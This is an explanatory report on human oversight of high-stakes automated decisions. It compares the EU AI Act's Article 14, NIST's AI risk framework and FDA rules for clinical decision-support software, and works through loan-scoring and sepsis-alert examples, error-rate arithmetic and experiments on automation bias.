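# Human Oversight of High-Stakes Automated Decisions: EU Article 14, NIST GOVERN and FDA Rules for Medical Software

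## Automated decisions, human overseers and the three sets of rules

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person monitors an automated system and can disregard, override, reverse or stop what it does. Overriding an output means replacing it with a different one. The overseer can be anyone an organisation assigns to watch a system's outputs or operation, such as a loan officer, a nurse or an engineer. Banks use automated systems to score loan applicants, hospitals to flag patients who may be getting worse, and public agencies to check claims for benefits. These systems make mistakes, and lawmakers and regulators have turned to human oversight as one remedy.

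Three sets of rules approach human oversight of automated decisions in quite different ways: Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the GOVERN function of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical software. To judge any of them, it helps to know how an automated decision is made and when a person can intervene.

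### From input to action

Most decisions of this kind go through four steps. The system takes in data about a case, called the input. A model, which is a formula or program written by hand or fitted to past cases, turns the input into an output, often a single number. The system compares that number with a threshold, then acts or does not act based on the result. If x is the input, f the model and t the threshold, the system acts when f(x) ≥ t.

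The model need not involve AI. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also covers systems that follow a programmer's fixed rules. The paper is from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data. The definition of an AI system on the European Commission's *Article 3* page is narrower because it requires the system to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A hand-written points table may therefore fall outside the AI Act even if a lender uses it to refuse someone a mortgage.

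Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will fail to repay, based on the applicant's income, debts and payment history. If the bank sets its cut-off at 8%, the system marks an applicant at 6% for approval and one at 9% for refusal. A loan officer sees the score, the proposed outcome and the file, and must confirm or override the proposal before the bank sends a letter.

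A hospital's sepsis alert follows the same four steps. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and its early signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. The software reads vital signs and laboratory results from the patient's electronic record, recalculates a risk score as new values arrive, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score crosses the threshold. Staff then examine the patient and order tests or treatment, or they dismiss the alert. Unlike the loan officer, who sees every case, hospital staff see only the cases the software flags, so when it misses a patient they have no alert to disagree with.

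In both places somebody has to choose the threshold, and the choice matters as much as the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are developing sepsis. At a low threshold, the software flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 98 other patients. Staff get 114 alerts, about one in seven of them right, and four sepsis cases are missed. At a higher threshold, the same software might flag 12 of the 20 and wrongly flag 20 others. Staff would then get 32 alerts, more than a third of them right, but eight sepsis cases would be missed. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, so the hospital makes a medical and managerial judgment about how to weigh them before any nurse sees an alert.

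Decision-support systems make a recommendation and leave the final choice to a human. The EDPS points out that by the time the person sees the recommendation, the software has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them. The person who makes the final choice may therefore have little influence over the steps that led to the recommendation.

### Where a person can stand

The loan officer approves each case. When a clinician monitors live risk scores across several wards, the alerts go out automatically and the clinician intervenes if something looks wrong. A credit manager who reviews last month's refusals can't help those applicants unless the bank reopens their files, but can still change the cut-off for future applicants. Someone usually more senior decides whether the organisation uses the system at all, for which cases and within what limits.

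Specialists usually describe these positions in relation to a loop, but they define the terms differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places a human "in the loop" when that person approves each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and intervening in exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, written by an expert group, use the terms human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. Their definition of "in the loop", reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, requires only the capability to intervene in every decision cycle. A supervisor who can veto decisions but is not obliged to would be in the loop under the expert group's definition and on the loop under the 2026 one.

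Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal distinction based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision results, the person is a "gate", a necessary link in the process. If the system's output takes effect anyway, the person is a "switch", able to redirect a process that runs without them. They illustrate the difference with two adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. The scale treats this as one more step towards autonomy, but if the supervisor is absent, the computer can carry out none of its suggestions at level 5 and all of them at level 6.

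Under this test, a compulsory signature is a gate even if the person signs mechanically. The amount of time that passes does not determine the category. If a bank holds the day's refusals overnight and releases them after a manager has looked through the batch, the manager can still stop any of them, and Baum and Laux class this with live monitoring. A review after the letters have gone out can change only future decisions.

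They add a further position, in which a person sets the boundaries beforehand and revises them with experience. Their example is automatic emergency braking in cars. No driver can correct the braking as it happens, but somebody can adjust how readily the brakes come on. The hospital committee that sets and revises the sepsis threshold does similar work.

One person can hold different positions for different decisions. A doctor is at most a switch when the software issues a sepsis alert, since it does so unprompted, but is a gate for the treatment, since no antibiotic reaches the patient without an order. Saying that a hospital keeps "a human in the loop" is therefore informative only if it is clear which decision is meant.

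Baum and Laux draw a stronger conclusion, which is open to dispute. In their view, an overseer is always someone whom the organisation has prepared and placed to monitor a process and intervene from outside it. A loan officer who clicks "confirm" on every file is part of the process, and becomes an overseer only by also stepping back to monitor it. This is stricter than ordinary usage, in which an officer with the power to override counts as overseeing the system. The ordinary usage is more convenient for comparing different bodies of rules, but Baum and Laux are right that processing files and overseeing the process are separate jobs. The officer's first job is to get through the files, and noticing that they have started to look odd takes a separate effort.

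Where the same person has to both carry out a task and oversee it, other people can supply some of the detachment that person lacks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the people who carry out a task with an AI system from those who oversee how the task goes. Its example is software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. Radiologists and emergency doctors use the software's flags to make a diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, while clinical safety officers watch for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from those in the training data. The framework also divides oversight into a real-time layer, where people can halt or change single outputs, a systemic layer, where they look at aggregate behaviour and can retrain or redesign the system, and a compliance layer, where they enforce legal and contractual duties. In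 the bank, the loan officer, the team that maintains the model and the compliance department would handle these layers respectively.

An overseer's position does not determine how independent their judgment is. Baum and Laux contrast a judge who weighs a reoffending score alongside separate legal reasoning with an intensive care clinician who has long used an early-warning system. The clinician can override the system's priorities, adjust its alarm thresholds or escalate a case it did not flag. But years of alerts have also shaped the clinician's sense of what a dangerous trajectory looks like, and that habit persists even when the clinician overrules the software. The example is a thought experiment, unsupported by measurements. If it is right, though, experience with a system has a drawback as well as a benefit, because an overseer who has learned to assess patients from the model's output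 will tend to miss the same patients that the model fails to flag.

Unlike the other decisions, the decision whether to use the system at all can be made without hurry. The University of York divides human control into intervening during operation, which works only where people have the time, knowledge and skills, and assessing beforehand whether anyone understands the technology well enough to deploy it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) likewise provides for an initial "go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy a system. For software that acts faster than people can follow, or on more cases than they can read, this may be the last point at which human judgment has full effect.

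### What makes a decision high-stakes

"High-stakes" is an everyday term, while "high-risk AI system" is a legal category in the AI Act. A system falls into that category because of its use or the regulated product it belongs to, and must then meet the Act's strictest requirements. The two terms largely overlap, and both depend on how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the decision affects people's rights.

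The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Its definition of a "serious incident", also on the European Commission's page, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A breach of those obligations counts even if it causes no physical or financial damage.

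The sepsis alert is the clearer case of severe and irreversible harm. A patient whom the software misses may die or lose organ function within hours or days, and a later review cannot undo that harm. Each false alarm does less damage, but false alarms lead to needless tests and antibiotics and take staff away from other patients. A bank can reconsider a loan refusal the next week, but only if the applicant complains or somebody checks, and by then the house may have gone to another buyer. A wrong approval can also do harm by leaving a family with a debt it cannot repay.

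Rights are a bigger concern in the bank. A model trained on past lending decisions may score applicants from one ethnic group lower than others who are equally able to repay, and a single cut-off then repeats the error across thousands of applications. Each refusal may look reasonable on its own, so a loan officer who approves cases one at a time can't easily see the pattern. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues assign checks on fairness between groups to oversight that uses aggregate data over days or weeks.

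The choice of which oversight positions to fill therefore depends partly on the stakes, and no single position suits every decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates case-by-case approval as the strongest form of control, but also the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring avoids holding up decisions but depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing aggregate results scales well but catches harm to individuals late. The same work recommends layering the three, with case-by-case approval reserved for decisions that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people. Similarly, the EDPS (2026) says in a checklist for human intervention that processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk needs more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight, while lower risks may justify lighter oversight.

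### Three sets of rules and their legal force

The AI Act is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States" under the amended *Article 113*, so national parliaments do not have to pass their own laws first. *Article 113* also sets the dates when parts of the Act start to apply. The duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, do not yet apply. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, among which Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of high-risk use. The stated aim of oversight in the European Commission's *Article 14* is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

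The Act divides its duties mainly between two parties. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software company sells the scoring system to the bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a system for its own use is both. The loan officer is neither, because employees use the system under the bank's authority.

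NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), or AI RMF, is voluntary, though a contract or a regulator can make parts of it mandatory. NIST, a standards and measurement agency, wrote it at the direction of a 2020 act of Congress. The framework is not specific to any sector or use, so a bank and a hospital can both work from it. It has four functions, GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE, and an organisation may adopt all, some or none of their categories. NIST is revising version 1.0 after the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it, among other things, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

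The FDA applies a binding statute, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and issues guidance explaining how it interprets the statute. Whether a product counts as a medical device under the statute depends largely on its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients for which the manufacturer offers it. In December 2016 Congress excluded certain software functions from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January of that year, sets out which decision-support functions the agency considers excluded. Such guidance does not bind manufacturers, who may satisfy the statute in another way. In practice, companies tend to be cautious about departing from it because the FDA also judges their products.

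Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives information or recommendations for decisions about a patient's care. Software as a medical device (SaMD) is software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware medical device. A program on a hospital's ordinary servers can qualify as SaMD, but the code that runs an infusion pump does not. The two categories overlap. The sepsis alert is CDS under any interpretation, and four criteria in the statute determine whether it is also a device that the FDA can regulate.

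## What an overseer needs in order to correct a system

A loan officer can have a button marked "override" and still be unable to correct the scoring system. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be mainly the reduction of risk, and derive from it four things an overseer needs: causal power (some available action would avert the harm), epistemic access (the overseer knows that the harm is coming and which action would avert it), self-control (the overseer can decide on that action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (the overseer wants to do so).

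On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold, at least to the degree the setting requires. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that assesses university applicants, it may be enough that staff can ignore a recommendation and report the problem to the supplier. The definitions depend heavily on the word "sufficient", though. An overseer's knowledge is sufficient if it is enough to achieve the aim of the oversight, so nobody can use the definition alone to predict whether an arrangement will work, and it is more useful for finding which condition is not met.

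### How a loan officer can fall short

Causal power means the overseer can actually change the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or intervening in a workplace where everyone ignores what the overseer does. A loan officer has a pseudo-option if the override only adds a comment to the file and the refusal letter goes out anyway.

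*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study by the German research institute HIIG, draws on interviews with people in the business. The banks' software sorts credit applications by traffic light: green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow cases go to a risk analyst. Front-desk staff talk to the applicants and can see the scores, but have no authority over green or red cases. The person most likely to hear that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave therefore cannot change the result. One adviser recalled parents on leave for whom he had thought a mortgage impossible, until a caseworker told him to process the application manually.

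That adviser had a way round the score but did not know it, which is a failure of epistemic access. Epistemic access means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what the overseer can do about it. Gaube and colleagues divide this into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly, and a loan officer can fail at any of these. The screen may show "9%, refuse" without reasons, the dip in income may be on a page of the file that nobody opens, or the officer may see the dip and wrongly conclude that the applicant lost a job. HIIG also found bank employees who did not know whether their software followed fixed rules or used AI, and warns that such staff may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

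An explanation of the score is only of limited help to an overseer. The EDPS points out in its 2025 TechDispatch paper on oversight that explanations tend to clarify routine decisions and may not reveal that the system can't handle a particular case. A neat explanation can even make a bad output more convincing. The EDPS still wants decisions to be explainable, and notes that many scholars prefer models simple enough to read, such as decision trees, when the stakes are high.

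In this scheme, self-control means being able to choose any of the available actions and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The loan officer can lose focus in the same way by the hundredth file of the day. The officer knows how to check the file and has the power to change it, but just reads the number and clicks "confirm".

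*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) provides some evidence that this happens in banks. In one month, 30 credit officers at a large bank decided 26,501 requests to restructure loans, an average of 46 a day each. Adjusted for the loans' recorded risks, the approval rate for a typical request was about 36% before 11:00 and 32% between 13:00 and 14:00. It recovered in mid-afternoon and dropped again after 17:00. Refusal was the easy default, and Baer and Schnall estimate that the extra refusals cost the bank $509,023 in repayments that month.

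However, time of day is only a rough measure of tiredness. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* examines nurses who rated the urgency of incoming calls. Their ratings also shifted over the day, but the researchers gave this little weight because the mix of calls probably shifted too. The main tests used calls that reached a tired or a fresh nurse more or less by chance, and found no sign of decision fatigue. The bank's midday dip therefore suggests fatigue but does not establish it, and breaks may not fix it.

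An officer can have all of this and still not want to intervene. Sterz and colleagues say an overseer has fitting intentions if they mean to reduce risks while giving other people's interests suitable weight. A prejudiced officer who overrides approvals for applicants of one nationality fails this test, and so does one who leaves bad scores alone because the bank pays per file closed. Good people can also fail it if they hold two conflicting roles, as when a manager responsible for both sales and fairness has to choose between them.

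Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, studied this choice among 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each pair. Some worked alone, some had advice from a model that used gender and nationality, and some from a model that ignored both. The two advised groups followed their models equally often. In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Only 13 volunteers took part in those sessions, so the second finding is much weaker than the first.

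Good intentions are also the hardest condition to engineer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, though a satisfying job may encourage good ones. Sterz and colleagues note that requiring officers to justify each override in writing may make them more careful, or may lead them to agree with the software to avoid writing a report.

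### How the EDPS changes the list

The EDPS adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with agency, meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. The obstacles it has in mind are mostly social. An operator may fear the consequences of overriding the software if it turns out to have been right, or may feel unqualified to contradict it.

The two versions differ in practice. An alert, rested officer whose manager forbids overrides has self-control in the original sense but no agency in the EDPS's sense. Sterz and colleagues would classify the problem as a lack of causal power. An officer who has full authority but is half asleep still formally meets the EDPS's condition. The EDPS discusses inattention elsewhere in its paper, but a bank policy that copied only the four conditions would not cover fatigue.

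The paper also lists 12 assumptions that the EDPS considers mistaken. Several take one of the conditions for granted: that operators have the authority to decide, have working tools to override the system, know what to do, are able to do it, or mean well. Others concern things that no overseer can supply, such as a system that hands over control when it meets an unusual case. A system's output can be highly uncertain even when the system has no mechanism for passing the case to a person. An applicant with a credit history from abroad might get a 9% and a refusal, and nothing on the screen would prompt the officer to look twice. It is up to whoever builds the software to fix this.

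The EDPS also rejects the idea that oversight can make up for a defective system, partly because an organisation that counts on people to catch errors may test its software less thoroughly. Oversight could then increase the number of errors that reach the overseer.

### When checking lowers the error rate

Even a well-placed overseer makes two kinds of mistake, and simple arithmetic shows when these outweigh the benefit. Let the system's output be wrong in a share e of cases. The overseer corrects a share h of the wrong outputs, and wrongly overturns a share f of the right ones. After review, the errors are those the overseer left standing plus those the overseer introduced:

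final error = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Oversight lowers the error rate only if e·h > (1 − e)·f. Rearranged, the system's own error rate has to exceed f/(h + f).

The figures below are illustrative. They assume an officer who corrects 60% of wrong outputs (h = 0.6).

| System's error rate (e) | Right outputs overturned (f) | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Errors added per 1,000 cases | Final error rate |
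|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 3.9% |
| 5% | 4% | 30 | 38 | 5.8% |
| 1% | 2% | 6 | 20 | 2.4% |

If the system errs 5% of the time, the officer reduces errors when f is 2% and adds to them when f is 4%. The officer is as good in the last row as in the first, but the system is better, so the same review more than doubles the error rate. This officer's review reduces errors only when the system's error rate is above about 3.2%. A bank that improves its model may therefore need to narrow the human check.

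Telling officers to be more suspicious can backfire. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) explain why in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, using signal detection theory, a standard account of how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, or how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, or how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. Greater suspicion changes only the bias, so h and f rise together. In the simplest version of the theory, where the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the officer from the first row who pushes h up to 80% would also push f up to about 7%. The final error would then be 7.8%, worse than with no review. Greater sensitivity can raise h without raising f, and it has to come from better information or from training, for example on real system failures.

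The formula is also a weak test, because it compares the overseen system only with the same system without oversight. The most demanding goal that Gaube and colleagues describe is for people and software together to do better than either would alone. If the officers would err in 3% of cases without seeing a score, a combined error rate of 3.9% is a reason to switch the software off.

A bank has to measure all three quantities on its own staff and cases, because they don't come with the software. The EDPS likewise says in its 2026 checklist that effectiveness depends on how an organisation designs and implements oversight. The bank also can't infer h from staff expertise, since in one study that the EDPS cites, radiologists at every level of experience became less accurate when the software's suggestion was wrong.

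### Unequal costs and limited hours

Errors are rarely equally bad, but counting them gives each the same weight. Let W be the loss the overseer prevents by correcting a wrong output, and R the loss from overturning a right one. Oversight reduces total loss only if e·h·W > (1 − e)·f·R.

In the earlier sepsis example, the low threshold produced 114 alerts, 98 of them false and 16 real. Suppose staff rightly dismiss 49 of the false alerts and wrongly dismiss one real one. They prevent 49 errors and add one, but if one untreated case of sepsis does more harm than 49 needless work-ups, patients would have been better off had staff acted on every alert.

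By refusing everyone above an 8% risk of default, the bank has already set a relative cost for its two errors, perhaps without noticing. That cutoff makes sense if an unpaid loan costs the bank about 11.5 times as much as turning away a good customer (92 divided by 8). At that ratio, an officer who rechecks approvals could refuse 11 good applicants for every bad loan stopped and still save the bank money. The applicants would presumably weigh the errors differently, but the calculation leaves out their losses unless someone decides to include them.

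Review also has a cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for when to review data that software reads from financial documents. Review is worthwhile only if an item's chance of being wrong exceeds r + c/L, where r is the chance that it is still wrong after review, c is the cost of a review, and L is the loss from an error. If r is 2% and a review costs 1% of the loss, only items with more than a 3% chance of error are worth reviewing.

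The main burden on the bank is staff time. If it decides 1,000 applications a day and an officer spends three minutes on each, review takes 50 hours, which is more than six people working eight hours without a break. With the figures in the table's first row, this removes a net 11 errors, or one for every four and a half hours of work. If one officer reviews all 1,000 files in an eight-hour day, each file gets under 29 seconds, and there is no reason to expect h to stay at 60%. At the pace of the credit officers whom Baer and Schnall studied, the same number of files would have required about 22 people, although those officers reviewed hard cases that their bank's algorithm had not settled.

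Reviewing only the doubtful cases takes less staff time. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes software that decides cases above an upper threshold or below a lower one and sends the rest to people. If the model's probabilities are accurate and the aim is to get the most decisions right, a fixed number of reviews helps most on the cases nearest 50%. If one kind of error is worse than the other, reviews help most on the cases nearest the cut-off, which is 8% for the bank. HIIG's yellow light puts this kind of selective review into practice.

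Reviewing only the cases most likely to be wrong can leave fewer errors than reviewing every case. Suppose 30 of the bank's 50 daily errors fall among 200 borderline applications. The officer from the first row reviews only those 200, which takes ten hours, corrects 18 errors and adds about three. The final error rate is 3.5%, compared with 3.9% for reviewing all 1,000, because the officer no longer reverses correct decisions on the easy cases. The advantage would shrink if borderline applications are also harder for people, which seems likely.

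It would also fail if the model were confidently wrong about some group of applicants, since their files would never reach the officer. The EDPS raises the same concern about reviewing samples of past decisions, because errors affecting people whose cases aren't selected may go unnoticed. It recommends samples that represent different groups, with closer scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. A bank could follow that advice by adding a small random selection of the clear cases to the borderline ones.

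### What an error rate leaves out

An average can hide rare disasters. Suppose that on one day in 1,000 a data fault makes half of the bank's outputs wrong. This adds less than 0.05 percentage points to e over the long run, but on that day 500 applicants get the wrong answer. An officer who corrects 60% of them one file at a time still leaves 200. A manager who notices the pattern early and stops the system can spare most of the 500, which the formula doesn't account for. However, it is hard to stay alert for such a rare event. The EDPS describes one remedy from X-ray screening, where software inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and tells the screeners whether they caught them.

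The formula also leaves out the applicant's ability to contest a decision. It counts a wrong refusal as one error whether the applicant can get it reversed within a week or it stands permanently. To contest a decision, the applicant needs an explanation clear enough to argue with and a person with the power to reopen the file. The EDPS adds that affected people often notice failures that developers and auditors miss, so appeals can also help the bank find its errors.

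Accountability is another reason to involve a person, but it is easily abused. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An officer with 29 seconds per file hardly meets these conditions. Organisations may blame such people anyway, making them what the EDPS, borrowing a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish, calls a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that overseers can tell when they lack real control. In an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the outcome than those who had one. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, raises the question of whether a human's mere presence implies accountability or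 is largely symbolic. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, presence is not enough, so a bank that wants someone to answer for its refusals has to give that person the time and authority to prevent them.

Some people also argue, on grounds of dignity, that an applicant is owed a hearing by someone who can understand their circumstances, whether or not that person is more accurate than the model. Baum and Laux help separate this argument from error correction. They describe oversight as corrective, but say a person can also be a constitutive part of the decision, which they think EU data protection law requires in some cases. Someone who values the hearing for its own sake might accept a slightly higher error rate in exchange for it, but an applicant might not if a tired officer wrongly refused them after the software had recommended approval.

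## Why overseers miss errors: the experiments

Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a loan officer confirms a refusal although the file shows a steady income. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert appeared, as when a nurse walks past a confused, feverish patient whose sepsis score stayed below the threshold. Both reduce the share of wrong outputs that an overseer corrects. Researchers first described the bias in aviation and later in medicine. Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act now mentions it, as does the FDA when it discusses decision-support software.

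Most of the experiments come from medicine, where researchers usually know the right answer. A bank often can't tell if it decided correctly, because nobody finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### Following wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image the radiologists saw a rating they believed came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figure fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced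 ones.

The radiologists never rated the images without a suggestion, so the drop combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit from correct ones. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) compared clinicians' diagnoses of written cases with and without an AI model's predictions. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary (2023), a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the unaided baseline, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

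*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also compared readings with and without software. Nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. When the software marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% when they read the same scans without it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without the software. Experience seems to have protected them fully here and only partly in the mammogram experiment, but each group supplied just 30 readings per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

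A person can also arrive at the same wrong answer as the software without copying it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses in some consultations and ran unseen in the rest. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. Only the 17-point difference could come from the display, and it was not statistically significant. A bank that counts how often its officers agree with incorrect scores, without checking what they would have decided alone, will overestimate automation bias.

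Some of the effect may have little to do with machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

### Missing what the system misses

Errors of omission are harder to study because the researcher has to measure what people do when nothing appears on the screen. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues (2026), in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately filled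 the test with AI errors, but the comparison with unaided reading is fairly direct evidence that a missing prompt can do harm.

With a hospital's sepsis alert, the size of the danger depends on how many cases the software misses. Sánchez cites an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system used at hundreds of US hospitals. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. If nurses were reassured by the absence of an alert, they would be wrong about two of every three patients with sepsis. The test measured only the software's performance, so it does not show whether nurses did this.

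### Checking a language model's advice

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give advice in fluent prose, which may make their errors harder to notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what such models can do and how to evaluate their output. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half had the model's original recommendations, and the other half had a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

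Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. That is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, the loss there was about 28 points. The leading diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, although they didn't have to.

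The trial had no group working without the model, so we can't tell how the misled doctors would have done alone. Some of the 14 points may reflect help they did not receive rather than harm from the errors. Only the harm would be a reason for a hospital not to buy such a tool. Cusacovich and colleagues did compare assisted with unaided work. Doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. That net benefit includes the cases where the assistant was wrong. But one of the researchers is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer, and doctors in the unaided group were not allowed to look anything up, although they would do so in practice.

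### Overseers who distrust the system

People also reject good advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Gaudeul and colleagues observed it in the European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending, in which some professionals received advice from a discriminatory model and others from a fair one.

The researchers first recruited 528 people as applicants to provide real outcomes to predict. Each applicant did timed sums, to represent work, and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to return, to represent repaying a loan. Models trained on the results then graded applicants for the professionals, who each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs and earned more if the person they picked had done well. The discriminatory model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

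Without advice, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair model, they favoured neither gender. With the discriminatory model, they favoured men, even though they had been told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Nationality bias persisted even with the fair model. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italian ones.

Yet participants did not follow either model closely. Even when the model's grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. The professionals who had advice took on some of the model's bias but earned no more than those without advice.

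In the lending task, the discriminatory model was right for 91.7% of applicants and the fair one for 84.5%, although the researchers did not check these figures on a separate set of people. A bank loan officer whose pay depends on repayments would therefore have done best by following the discriminatory model. Counting errors would not reveal the discrimination, because a correct prediction counts as correct even if it relies on nationality.

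Other research on hiring suggests far more deference, as reported in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026). Because these results differ so much, it would be unwise for a bank to assume that its own officers trust the software too much. They may trust it too little, in which case warning them against automation bias would make the problem worse.

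### When errors are rare

Wrong advice is common in these experiments. The advice was wrong for 30% of the test images in the mammogram experiment and for half of the flawed group's cases in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. By contrast, a loan officer's software might be wrong once in 100 files.

It is hard to stay alert for errors that rare, and Sánchez notes that this vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Even a rested officer has little reason to study the next file closely after 99 correct ones, because close study takes time and almost never finds an error.

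When a system is rarely wrong, a larger share of an officer's overrides are mistakes. The officer in the earlier example corrects 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly overturns 2% of right ones. If the system is wrong in 30% of cases, as in the mammogram test, about 93% of this officer's overrides are correct. The share falls to 61% at a 5% error rate and to 23% at a 1% error rate. At 1%, more than three overrides in four replace a right answer with a wrong one, so an officer who received feedback would learn that disagreeing with the software is usually a mistake, and might reasonably stop. This would look like complacency from outside, and nobody would catch the system's rare errors.

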